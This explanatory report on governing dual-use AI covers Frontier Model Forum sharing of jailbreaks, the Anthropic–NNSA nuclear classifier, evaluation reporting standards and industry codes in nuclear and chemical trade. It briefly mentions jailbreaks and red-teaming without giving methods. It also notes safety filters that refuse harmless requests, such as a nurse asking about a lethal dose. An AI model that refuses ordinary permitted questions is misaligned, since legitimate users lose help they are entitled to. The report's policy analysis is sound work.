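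In March 2025, after a year of work with their experts and lawyers, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. The first is weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

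Only the Frontier Model Forum's six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) take part in its information sharing. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine permitted uses for the information they receive, including better safeguards, safety tests and preparation for incidents. A company that learns of a flaw in a rival's model may therefore use the information to protect its own model, but not to make it more competitive in other ways. The Forum designed its legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, so they deal with two of the problems a roundtable faces. The Forum also wants to keep sharing separate from legal duties to report incidents, because companies would share less if taking part could trigger a report.

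According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. The Forum has also used the shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that either a student or an attacker might ask. Before the agreement, it had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat reports.

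It is much harder to tell how well the agreement works. The Forum says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gives no figures and describes no particular improvement. An online comment headed *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see whether or how anyone would enforce it. The commenter still supports the idea, because company lawyers may approve sharing safety research with other developers but not publishing it.

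Members may also have used the Forum to protect their business. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum about Chinese attempts to copy their models by training on the models' answers. If this second-hand account is right, Chinese developers have another reason to distrust a body made up entirely of American companies.

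The Forum plans to test sharing with other leading AI companies first and to look for suitable ways to share with governments. In June 2026, its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that the system was in place and listed the same six member companies.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA worked across a secrecy barrier

A company cannot easily find out whether its model can reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons, because the people who could judge the answers may not be allowed to explain what is wrong with them. Anthropic and the NNSA found a partial solution in joint tests. They began working together in April 2024, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests that November. The previous month, President Biden had called on the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, and other agencies to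 test AI in classified settings.

The work had four stages, which Anthropic described in August 2025:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development and not energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.
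4. Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The two sides then repeated the process to improve it.

Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to give the NNSA its users' conversations, and the NNSA did not have to reveal classified knowledge. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

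In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were concerning, whereas real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare. The accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to performance in everyday use.

The absence of false alarms in the test also doesn't show that they would be rare in use. If there were a little over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags as many as 4 per cent of harmless conversations could pass a test of that size without a mistake. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 40,000 false alarms.

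The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of its real traffic. During tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which looks at several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. This is a useful blind test, but Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic.

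Anthropic's account does not describe the indicators on the list or what the NNSA's testers managed to get from Claude. The public therefore knows that a safeguard exists and roughly how well it did in a small test, but not how serious the original problem was. The NNSA helped check the results, which makes them more credible than a company's word alone, although both partners had an interest in presenting the project as a success.

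Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way. The forum now lists a group on AI and nuclear risks among its activities, but this does not show that another company has built a similar tool.

The partnership also depended on relations between Anthropic and the US government. In February 2026, during a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department then began to review all its contracts with the company and its uses of Claude. Anthropic could keep running its existing classifier, but it would need the NNSA's experts to update the list. The dispute therefore put the nuclear safeguard at risk, although neither side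 had criticised it.

### The case for publication

Critics of private sharing argue that outsiders need to see the evidence because companies have a stake in the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The paper says the reports AI companies publish with new models often omit basic facts about how they tested for dangerous abilities, so readers cannot judge the conclusions. It does not accuse AI companies of conduct like Volkswagen's or Merck's.

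Better reports would let other researchers find mistakes and improve the tests, which are still new. Governments could avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and could prepare for dangerous abilities before models have them. This matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back after release.

McCaslin and colleagues therefore wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives for different types of test. They cover six subjects:

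- the threat that the test is meant to measure, and what result would rule it in or out
- the number and type of questions, and how people or programs graded the answers
- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities
- the model's scores and how uncertain they are
- how human experts or another comparison group performed
- what the company concluded, how long it had to study the results before release and whether anyone disagreed

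STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could score well by carefully describing a poor test, but readers would then be able to see that the test was poor. Small details can matter a lot. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, for example, it changed a published set of laboratory questions from multiple choice to open answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not safely compare the score with earlier ones unless they knew exactly what had changed.

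Companies could meet most of the 28 criteria with little risk. Publishing the number of questions, the model version or the existence of a disagreement would hardly help anyone make a weapon. Sample questions and the methods testers used to get the best answers are more sensitive. Safety therefore conflicts with openness for only a fairly small part of what companies leave out.

### A middle course and its limits

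For the sensitive part, McCaslin and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the company removes the dangerous details from its public report, shows them to an independent third party such as a national AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that reviewer. This fits what the companies told UNODA and SIPRI, since government institutes were among the bodies they were willing to trust. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with selected outside organisations, so the main addition is the reviewer's public statement.

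A 2026 review shows that outsiders can assess material a company withholds from the public. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. That part covered AI that automates research, not weapons, but the method would be the same. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, and commented on what Anthropic had removed. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) published an updated review and promised another if the final wording affected its opinions.

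The arrangement is weaker when the company decides whether a review takes place. In August 2026, Anthropic removed an incident from a later risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could demand an outside audit of such reports but had not done so. The risk report also changed the threshold for Anthropic's strictest concerns about novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Critics could argue about the new threshold because Anthropic had published it, but not about the missing incident.

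Third-party review works well for hazardous details and trade secrets, and it avoids most competition problems because the reviewer is not a rival. But it does not remove every legal obstacle. The reviewer needs a clearance to judge classified material, and may need to be in the same country as the company to receive controlled technology. An American company is unlikely to show its most sensitive results to a Chinese institute, or a Chinese company to an American one. Each company could use a reviewer in its own country, provided both reviewers answered the same published questions. A government institute may not seem independent, especially if its government is the company's customer or is in litigation with it.

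The compromise addresses the companies' concern about hazards better than the critics' concern about trust. To satisfy the critics, somebody other than the company would have to decide when a review is necessary, and the reviewer would have to be free to publish an unfavourable opinion. The public statement should include what the reviewer saw, what the company withheld and who paid for the work. A convener can ask companies to bring such statements to a roundtable, so that the other participants have something to rely on without anyone revealing the details.

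## What AI companies and small firms told the experts

Because of these limits on disclosure, companies described their safeguards to UNODA and SIPRI mostly in general terms. Boulanin and colleagues published their findings in November 2025, after more than 200 experts had contributed to the project. Their report combines remarks from closed meetings with newspaper articles, company documents and briefs from the Frontier Model Forum, so readers often have to check the notes to see whether a claim about "companies" comes from a roundtable or a public source.

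### What the major companies said

The large companies said that a wide range of measures detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. A chatbot developer, for example, can remove harmful material from the training data and filter answers before users see them. A company can also check identities, monitor use, accept only certified users, limit the number or size of their requests, or refuse software updates to customers who break its rules.

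The companies also admitted that they could not foresee every way people might misuse a product or get round its safeguards. Boulanin and colleagues add that filters often block harmless requests because they are too sensitive to certain words. A filter might refuse a nurse who asks about a lethal dose, for example. Filters can also slow answers down, because many are separate AI systems running alongside the main model.

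It is difficult to know how much "many forms of misuse" covers, because the report gives no figures and companies can count only the misuse they notice. The companies' admissions of weakness are more convincing than their claims of success, since they had little to gain by exaggerating their weaknesses.

Testing before release has similar limits. Microsoft red-teams its models with its own staff, while OpenAI and Anthropic have also used outside specialists. OpenAI found that GPT-4's testers varied in creativity, motivation and skill, so a model may pass partly because its testers were unimaginative. Companies also lack agreed standards for these tests. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that it is hard to define when a model "significantly" helps someone make a biological weapon.

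### How Boston Dynamics detects armed robots

The most concrete example of a safeguard comes from Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot. Boulanin and colleagues report that the company developed its own methods to detect when somebody has armed one of its robot dogs, fired a weapon from it or taken it somewhere with gunfire. They cite the UNODA's *Fourth episode of the Responsible AI for Peace and Security Podcast* (2024), in which Brendan Schulman, the company's vice president of policy, discussed misuse.

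A shot from the robot itself is strong evidence of misuse because Boston Dynamics' terms of sale forbid using its products as weapons, but gunfire nearby is much weaker evidence. According to the company's *an ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities*, it works with police and military agencies, and customers use Spot to inspect suspicious packages and unexploded bombs. IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics’ Brendan Schulman on AI-enabled Robot Ethics* (2024) mentions a robotic police dog that was shot. To interpret an alert, staff therefore need to know who the customer is and how it planned to use the robot, which the company discusses with buyers before a sale.

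The report leaves out how often the detection works and what the company does after an alert. The method may also be hard to apply to chatbots. Attaching a gun to a robot physically changes the robot, but a request for a persuasive political speech may look the same whether it comes from a campaign volunteer or a foreign intelligence service.

Boston Dynamics does not think companies can prevent the misuse of robots on their own. In 2022 it and five other robotics companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) quotes their promise to explore technical features that could reduce the risk, and their request that policymakers prohibit misuse. By 2024 Boston Dynamics had helped to introduce bills on armed robots in three US states. It had a commercial reason to want such laws. It believed that a few people with makeshift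 armed robots were threatening public trust in the technology, and it could lose customers as a result even if its own robots stayed unarmed.

### What small firms asked for

Small firms, which rarely treated dual-use risk as a priority, said they felt far less equipped to deal with it than the major companies did. At their online roundtable, they said they lacked the resources for comprehensive risk assessments and asked for checklists, self-assessments and basic customer screening that a firm without a compliance team could use. Boulanin and colleagues also found, from evidence they describe as anecdotal, that small firms often lacked the vocabulary to connect their work with international security.

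Small firms could borrow much of what they need from export control. In a post on the project's blog, Kolja Brockmann describes the internal compliance programmes of companies that trade in controlled goods. These include staff training, lists of warning signs, limits on access to sensitive technology and "know-your-customer" checks. Compliance officers and ethics boards in the same organisation often have no contact with each other. A firm of 12 people probably has neither, but its manager can still ask the questions they would ask.

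The checklist below is an illustration for an invented firm that sells software for farm drones. The software plans routes and counts livestock.

| When | Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Could a user easily make the drone follow people or vehicles? | Restrict recognition to animals, or offer the wider feature only to approved customers |
| Before release | Will we publish code that would help someone do this? | Hold back that part, or ask users to identify themselves and state their purpose |
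| Before release | Might export controls apply to the software or the destination? | Ask the licensing authority before sending anything, including a download |
| Before sale | Is the buyer unwilling to explain what the software is for? | Do not deliver until it gives a name, an address and an intended use |
| Before sale | Is the order odd, such as 200 licences for a small farm? | Have a second person review it |
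| Before sale | Will the buyer resell the software? | Require the reseller to make the same checks |
| After sale | Has anyone reported military or criminal use? | Investigate, stop updates if necessary and contact the authorities |
| After sale | Did our checks miss something? | Record the case and change the checklist |

One named employee should have the power to stop a sale, because otherwise the person who answers the questions may also earn the commission. The firm should also find out in advance which authority to call. Boulanin and colleagues note that governments divide responsibility for the subject among ministries for the economy, the interior, foreign affairs and defence, as well as cybersecurity agencies.

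A checklist like this would mainly catch careless sales and clumsy buyers. A determined buyer can lie, use a fake company or adapt a drone bought from an ordinary shop, so small firms should not treat a completed form as proof that a product is safe.

### What professors and students said

Professors of robotics and AI told the organisers that academia gives researchers too few means and incentives to think about misuse. Many large universities have a review board that could help, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves. Researchers, especially junior ones, reportedly often publish without doing so, sometimes even when the rules require a review.

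Doctoral students found it hard to imagine how someone might misuse theoretical work, but the misuse of applied research is easier to imagine. For example, if a researcher posts a new algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, armed groups can download it without having to pass a drone firm's customer checks.

### Three disputes over governance

Participants broadly agreed that governments should act. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, have publicly supported national AI safety institutes. Boulanin and colleagues describe three disagreements about what else governments should do. They cite their own meetings only for the second and published articles for the other two, so their report tells us more about the general debate than about what companies said in private.

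The first dispute is whether companies can regulate themselves. Large companies argue that they have the technical expertise to write safety procedures, and that heavy regulation would slow innovation and help competitors in countries with looser rules. Many academics and civil society groups want governments to set basic requirements so that nobody can gain by skipping safety checks. The report largely supports this view because companies have released general-purpose models so quickly. The companies' expertise is a good reason to let them help design tests, but less so to let them judge their own results.

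The second dispute was whether rules should be national or international. The largest companies, which had doubts about the UN, preferred light national regulation, though they accepted that international coordination could make rules consistent and close loopholes. Many of the AI workers who favoured international rules thought only such rules could correct the economic and environmental harm that falls mainly on the Global South.

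Governments may end up with something between the two. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) examines what the Chinese and US presidents achieved on AI at a September 2026 summit and makes recommendations for the dialogue that will follow. An agreement between China and the United States could cover most of the leading developers without a UN agency, but it would give no say to the countries that most wanted international rules.

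The third dispute is whether commitments should be voluntary or binding. Companies like pledges because they are flexible, while academics and civil society groups have been more vocal in asking for enforceable rules. They clashed over the EU AI Act, when companies lobbied against a legal duty to evaluate whether their models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. EU governments settled on a voluntary code of practice, reportedly in part because methods for assessing these risks were too new to make compulsory.

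Boulanin and colleagues emphasise that companies face no fines for ignoring the code, but describe it as a tool for showing compliance with the Act, which does place requirements on general-purpose models. A company that rejects the code must therefore meet those requirements in another way. Although the argument about immature methods is reasonable, a law could still require companies to test for weapons risks and explain their methods without specifying which test to use.

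### Why a careful company may lose

The report's main argument for government action is that careful companies face a collective action problem. This argument comes from a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, which the report attributes to safety researchers from OpenAI.

In an invented example, two companies compete for a market worth 20 million euros, which they split equally if they release at the same time. If one releases while the other is still testing, it gets 16 million and the other gets 4 million. Testing costs 1 million. Every untested release costs each company an average of 3 million, because a scandal makes customers distrust the whole industry. The table gives the profits in millions, with company A first.

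| | B tests first | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 9 and 9 | 0 and 13 |
| A releases at once | 13 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

If B tests, A earns 13 million by releasing at once and 9 million by testing. If B releases at once, A earns 4 million by doing the same and nothing by testing. Either way, A earns 4 million more by skipping the tests, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip them and earn 4 million each, although they could have earned 9 million each if both had tested.

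A fine of 5 million for an untested release would solve the problem, because skipping the tests would then always be less profitable than testing. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 8 million.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that the first company to release wins many customers. If going first added only 1 million in sales, both companies would do better by testing. Boulanin and colleagues offer some evidence of a real race. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic reportedly launched their own products sooner, and many people who worked on safety at OpenAI left because they disagreed with the level of care it took. But a company that sells to hospitals or banks may gain less from speed, because these customers have more to lose from a faulty product.

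The example also assumes that the companies suffer when somebody misuses their products. But nearly all of the harm may fall on others, such as voters deceived by a fake recording or a hospital that pays a ransom. Without the damage from scandals, the two companies would each earn 10 million by skipping the tests and 9 million by testing. They would have no shared interest in being careful, so a voluntary agreement would be even less likely to work. The case for regulation would be stronger, but it would rest on harm to outsiders rather than on a collective action problem between companies.

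Companies also compete repeatedly. If A responds to B's untested release by never testing again, B gains 4 million once and then loses 5 million in every later round. That threat could keep both companies careful without any law. However, A must be able to see whether B ran its tests, and companies publish few technical details about their testing. New competitors can also enter the market without having agreed to anything.

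Companies behave better than the table suggests. The major ones pay for tests and safeguards that many countries do not legally require. Some companies that restrain themselves also ask governments to restrain everyone, as Boston Dynamics did with armed robots. Brockmann cites IBM, which gave up certain sales over ethical and human rights concerns and called for tighter government controls on surveillance products that use AI. This fits the report's view that careful companies fear losing business to less careful ones.

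The companies' warning about looser rules abroad is the same argument applied to countries. If one government regulates and another does not, the first may lose some of its industry. Companies conclude that national rules should be light, while the report concludes that governments should agree on minimum standards. Even without such an agreement, a large market such as the EU can apply its rules to any company that wants to sell there.

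### The handbook, podcasts and blog

UNODA and SIPRI turned much of the project into teaching material. Their handbook, published in July 2025, explains how decisions about developing and releasing AI affect the risk of misuse. Its most practical chapter, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), is a how-to guide of about 20 pages. UNODA promoted the handbook to technical audiences. UNODA says that in September 2025 it joined a robotics session hosted by Google DeepMind and Seoul National University at a conference in Seoul.

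UNODA's *Podcasts* lists the podcast's ten episodes. Allan Dafoe spoke about how Google DeepMind plans for severe risks from advanced models, and Chris Meserole about how members of the Frontier Model Forum use red-teaming. Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI discussed when researchers should keep parts of their work private. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic, questioned the hype around generative AI.

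Several of the blog's nine posts deal with problems that company safeguards do not address. Samuel Segun, a researcher at the Global Centre on AI Governance, wrote about open-source models. Segun reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorists and violent extremists, though they may not all have come from open models. In another post, Righetti and Boulanin called the 2022 robotics pledge "very narrow in scope" and urged engineers to identify other uses of robots that should be off-limits.

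### The recommendations

The November 2025 report is aimed mainly at people who work on international AI governance. Its recommendations cover four groups.

| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Academia | Set an example in research, teach responsible innovation in technical courses, reward it in peer review and promotion, and work with other disciplines |
| Industry | Explain how risk assessments work, give vetted outsiders access to models without safety restrictions, fund better tests and share good practice with small firms |
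| States | Support education, build independent testing facilities and give companies practical help, especially small ones |
| International organisations | Inform governments about the risks, coordinate their own work, and help countries share testing methods and resources |

The report's most specific recommendations are for industry. Outside testers often have to test a model with its filters on, so they cannot easily tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or the filters are blocking it. Access without those restrictions would help them tell the difference. The report also recommends that companies disclose how far they rely on governments and outside specialists for their assessments, which should reveal little to an attacker.

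One useful proposal for international organisations is a joint working group of UN bodies that deal with chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons, since no single UN body can currently cover the whole subject. The report also recommends that the UN's new scientific panel on AI keep peace and security as a standing agenda item.

The report argues for minimum standards, but none of its three specific recommendations to states is a binding rule. In the two-company example, free testing would save each company 1 million, but each would still earn 3 million more by skipping the tests. Public testing facilities would help more if they also made tests faster, because the delay costs a careful company much more than the test itself.

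The US government had turned against much AI regulation in 2025, and several European countries had become less worried about military uses of civilian technology after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Boulanin and colleagues therefore concentrated on steps that governments could take without a new international agreement. These suit small firms well, because those firms mainly lack money and knowledge, but the steps are less likely to slow a race between the largest developers.

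The report also claims that responsible innovation could prevent or reduce most of the risks it describes. This is plausible for misuse, where a developer can change a product or turn away a customer, but less so for structural risks such as mass unemployment or a military rivalry between states. Those would result from the progress of many companies at once, so a careful release does little to prevent them. The report does acknowledge that responsible innovation is not a "cure-all".

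### What followed in 2026

There is no public sign of a second series of company roundtables on civilian AI. SIPRI did use the closed format again on 9–10 September 2026, when it brought states and companies together in person to discuss how they could support the lawful development and use of military AI (SIPRI, 2026). A meeting on that subject would not necessarily cover cases such as a chatbot company's customer committing extortion or a small drone firm receiving a suspicious order.

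Two months later, SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examined the danger that companies could gain too much influence over the rules meant to govern them. The essay is about international talks on military AI, but the 2025 report raised a similar concern about civilian AI and advised governments to build their own expertise so that corporate interests would not steer their decisions. A government that learns about misuse mainly from the companies it regulates will struggle to challenge them.

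Small firms got a new guide in 2026 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rather than from UNODA or SIPRI. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) sets out a process with practical examples. Companies first build responsible conduct into their policies, then identify possible harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results and report on what they did. The process covers responsible business in general, so a drone firm would still have to add its own questions about weapons and suspicious customers.

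## Turning discussion into commitments

UNODA and SIPRI could not turn their roundtables into a code of conduct, because their mandate ruled out new standards. Conveners in other fields have had more freedom, and some got companies to sign something. The table lists seven cases, three of which concern AI or products that use it.

| Case | Convener | Participants | Duration | Text | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
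| Reactor exports | Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank | 11 companies | 2008–2011, then reviews until 2016 | Principles of Conduct | Review meetings between the companies |
| Chemicals | Governments, including Australia as host in 1989 | Producers of about 95% of the world's chemicals | 1978–1992 for the US industry | Chemical Weapons Convention | National laws and international inspections |
| Wiesbaden meetings | Germany and UNODA | More than 20 industry associations at the first | Since 2012 | Recommendations to governments | None for companies |
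| DNA synthesis | The companies themselves | 5 at first, later more than 30 | Since 2009 | Shared screening protocol | Condition of membership |
| Protein design | University of Washington researchers | More than 170 scientists | October 2023 to March 2024 | Values and commitments | None |
| Robots | The companies themselves | 6 companies | One open letter in 2022 | Pledge not to arm robots | None |
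| Frontier AI | Britain and South Korea | 16 companies, later 20 | Signed May 2024, first deadline February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Publicity only |

### How the reactor exporters agreed

In 2008 several countries that had never run a nuclear power plant wanted to buy one, and the sellers had few common rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Announcing the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2011), most of the binding international rules on nuclear exports dealt with the spread of weapons, and existing agreements applied to states but not explicitly to companies. Perkovich and Radzinsky, in *A common high standard for nuclear power plant exports*, found that no single agreement managed all the risks of selling a reactor abroad. A company could therefore win an order by asking fewer questions than its rivals about the buyer's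 safety regulator. If the plant had an accident, the whole industry would suffer.

Carnegie brought the main nuclear exporters together with independent experts in October 2008. The *History* (2020) published by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, lists eleven companies from Canada, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States that worked on the text over three years and seven rounds of talks. The experts included a former head of the US nuclear regulator and a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

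Carnegie's president, Jessica Mathews, said its independence had reassured the companies that nobody was trying to undermine another country's nuclear industry. A government with its own reactor company to promote would have struggled to give that assurance. Carnegie and two US foundations paid for the project, while the companies covered their own expenses. A competition lawyer attended every vendor meeting to keep the companies off commercially sensitive subjects.

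The companies finished the text in autumn 2010 and planned to announce it the following spring. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, they postponed the announcement and added some early lessons from the disaster. They published the Principles on 15 September 2011.

### What the Principles required

The *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), a later version, covers safety, security, the environment, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and ethics. Much of it requires a vendor to assess its customer. Before signing a contract, the vendor should have made "a reasonable judgment" that the buyer's country has the laws and institutions for a safe nuclear programme, or is developing them. The vendor should also be satisfied that the country will have a scheme to compensate accident victims in place before any fuel arrives.

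The non-proliferation principle adds less, because it mainly commits vendors to obey their own governments' export laws. If a customer country leaves the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), obstructs inspectors or tests a nuclear device, the vendor must consult its government and follow its instructions. Vendors do promise to favour designs that are harder to use for weapons, and to report serious concerns to their government and, where appropriate, to each other. But they only "welcome" agreements between governments that would require customers to accept the IAEA's stricter inspections.

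The Principles are voluntary and create "no legal duty". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011) announced nine adopters but listed ten names, probably because one was a joint venture between two of the others. South Korea's Doosan and the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) had helped to write the text but were not on the list. Neither Carnegie nor JAIF explains why.

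The reactor vendors' code left out CNNC, although World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* reported that the signatories included all current exporters. CNNC was building reactors in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed country that has never joined the NPT, so its exports raised obvious proliferation questions.

### What happened to the Principles

Each company was to apply the Principles through its own procedures, and JAIF's *About NuPoC* (2020) describes periodic meetings to review their progress. The fourth meeting took place in Toronto in September 2013. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *World's Leading Nuclear Power Plant Exporting Companies Hold Fourth Meeting* (2013) lists seven vendors that attended, and Areva, Westinghouse and Korea Electric Power are not among them. The participants compared their procedures, added a reference to guidance on safety culture and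 discussed one case study. Another Chinese company, SNPTC, observed while it considered joining.

Some companies acted on the text. For example, AREVA's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2013) recommends the Principles to the company's suppliers. But Carnegie's accounts do not name any sale that a vendor refused or changed because of the Principles. Carnegie had expected peer review and public scrutiny to keep the companies honest, but its press release from Toronto gave the public little to scrutinise because it contains no findings about individual companies.

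The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had planned to hand the daily work on the *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* to the vendors after December 2011, but it was still chairing the meetings in 2013, and it suspended the project in 2016. By then, the principles listed twelve adopters, none of them Chinese. Babcock & Wilcox was the only new adopter unrelated to an existing signatory.

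The market had changed too. *Leveling Up the Nuclear Trade Playing Field* (Levite and Dalton, 2017) described how financial trouble had pushed Westinghouse into bankruptcy and Areva into dissolution, leaving Russia and China as the main suppliers. Ariel Levite had helped lead the talks on the Principles, but now thought a "race to the bottom" in regulation was likely unless those two countries defended high standards. He and Toby Dalton wrote that Russia explicitly refused to make even existing standards a condition of supply. In 2020, three Japanese vendors told JAIF that they would still try to observe the Principles.

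This is a modest result for three years of talks and five years of follow-up. The companies produced a detailed text and learned from each other, but the most careful vendors lost market share, and the code did not protect them from less careful competitors.

### The chemical industry and its treaty

The chemical industry took decades to accept legal duties. American companies successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) traces the change in attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could ruin their image.

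In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90 per cent of US production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. The companies no longer made them, so a ban would cost them no sales, and opposing it would look terrible. They would also rather help shape the treaty than have governments present them with a finished one. Executives from ten large companies began meeting US officials regularly to discuss the negotiations.

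In September 1989, Australia hosted a conference in Canberra where producers of about 95 per cent of the world's chemicals met the diplomats who were negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The companies pledged to work with governments towards the ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, the major producers had previously disagreed about inspections, and Libya and Syria boycotted the conference. The pledge was not binding, but the conference led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators.

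Industry experts then helped design the inspections of commercial plants, partly to protect their trade secrets. The draft treaty concentrated on plants making dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. In June 1991 the industry associations made a less predictable proposal for random inspections of any plant that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would make cheating riskier and share the burden with competitors elsewhere. The negotiators widened the inspections, though less than the industry had suggested. The US government worried about inspectors visiting sensitive military sites, and some developing countries feared for their young chemical industries.

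It is debatable how much credit the chemical industry deserves. In ICCA's *Industry enhances cooperation with OPCW*, a representative of the global chemical association says its offer to open plants "anytime anywhere" produced a breakthrough. The Office of Technology Assessment regarded secrets at military and intelligence sites as a much greater problem than trade secrets. It also credited the end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of chemical weapons with giving governments a reason to finish the treaty. But IDSA (2012), an Indian defence think tank, considers the support of industry and civil society critical to many countries' ratification.

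The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Member states must pass laws that bind their companies. Plants that handle certain chemicals in large enough quantities report on them every year and accept visits from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For the chemicals with the widest commercial use, inspectors give 120 hours' notice, which gives staff time to cover confidential equipment, and stay no more than 24 hours.

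By 2017, according to ICCA, inspectors had made about 2,000 visits to industrial plants and found no relevant infringements. This record is encouraging, but the claim comes from the industry and covers only declared sites. About a third of member states had still not passed the necessary laws, and there had recently been chemical weapons attacks in Syria. The treaty has made it much harder for an ordinary company to join a weapons programme unnoticed, but it cannot stop a government that is willing to break the ban.

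The chemical industry still works with the OPCW. An exchange of letters formalized the relationship (OPCW, 2015). Senior OPCW staff now sit on a joint committee with ICCA (OPCW, 2023), and a wider industry group coordinates practical work. OPCW's *Twelfth Annual Meeting of Representatives of the Chemical Industry and National Authorities* (2025) invited industry associations and government officials to Doha that October. In 2026 the OPCW ran a three-day course on inspections for regulators and companies in Kuala Lumpur (Indian Chemical News, *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*). AI roundtables have no comparable body to keep the discussion going after a project's funding ends.

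### The Wiesbaden meetings

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Companies make, store and ship many of the goods involved, so Germany and UNODA started a series of industry conferences in Wiesbaden. UNODA (2012) reports that more than 20 industry associations attended the first conference, held in April 2012 with funding from Norway, the United States and the EU.

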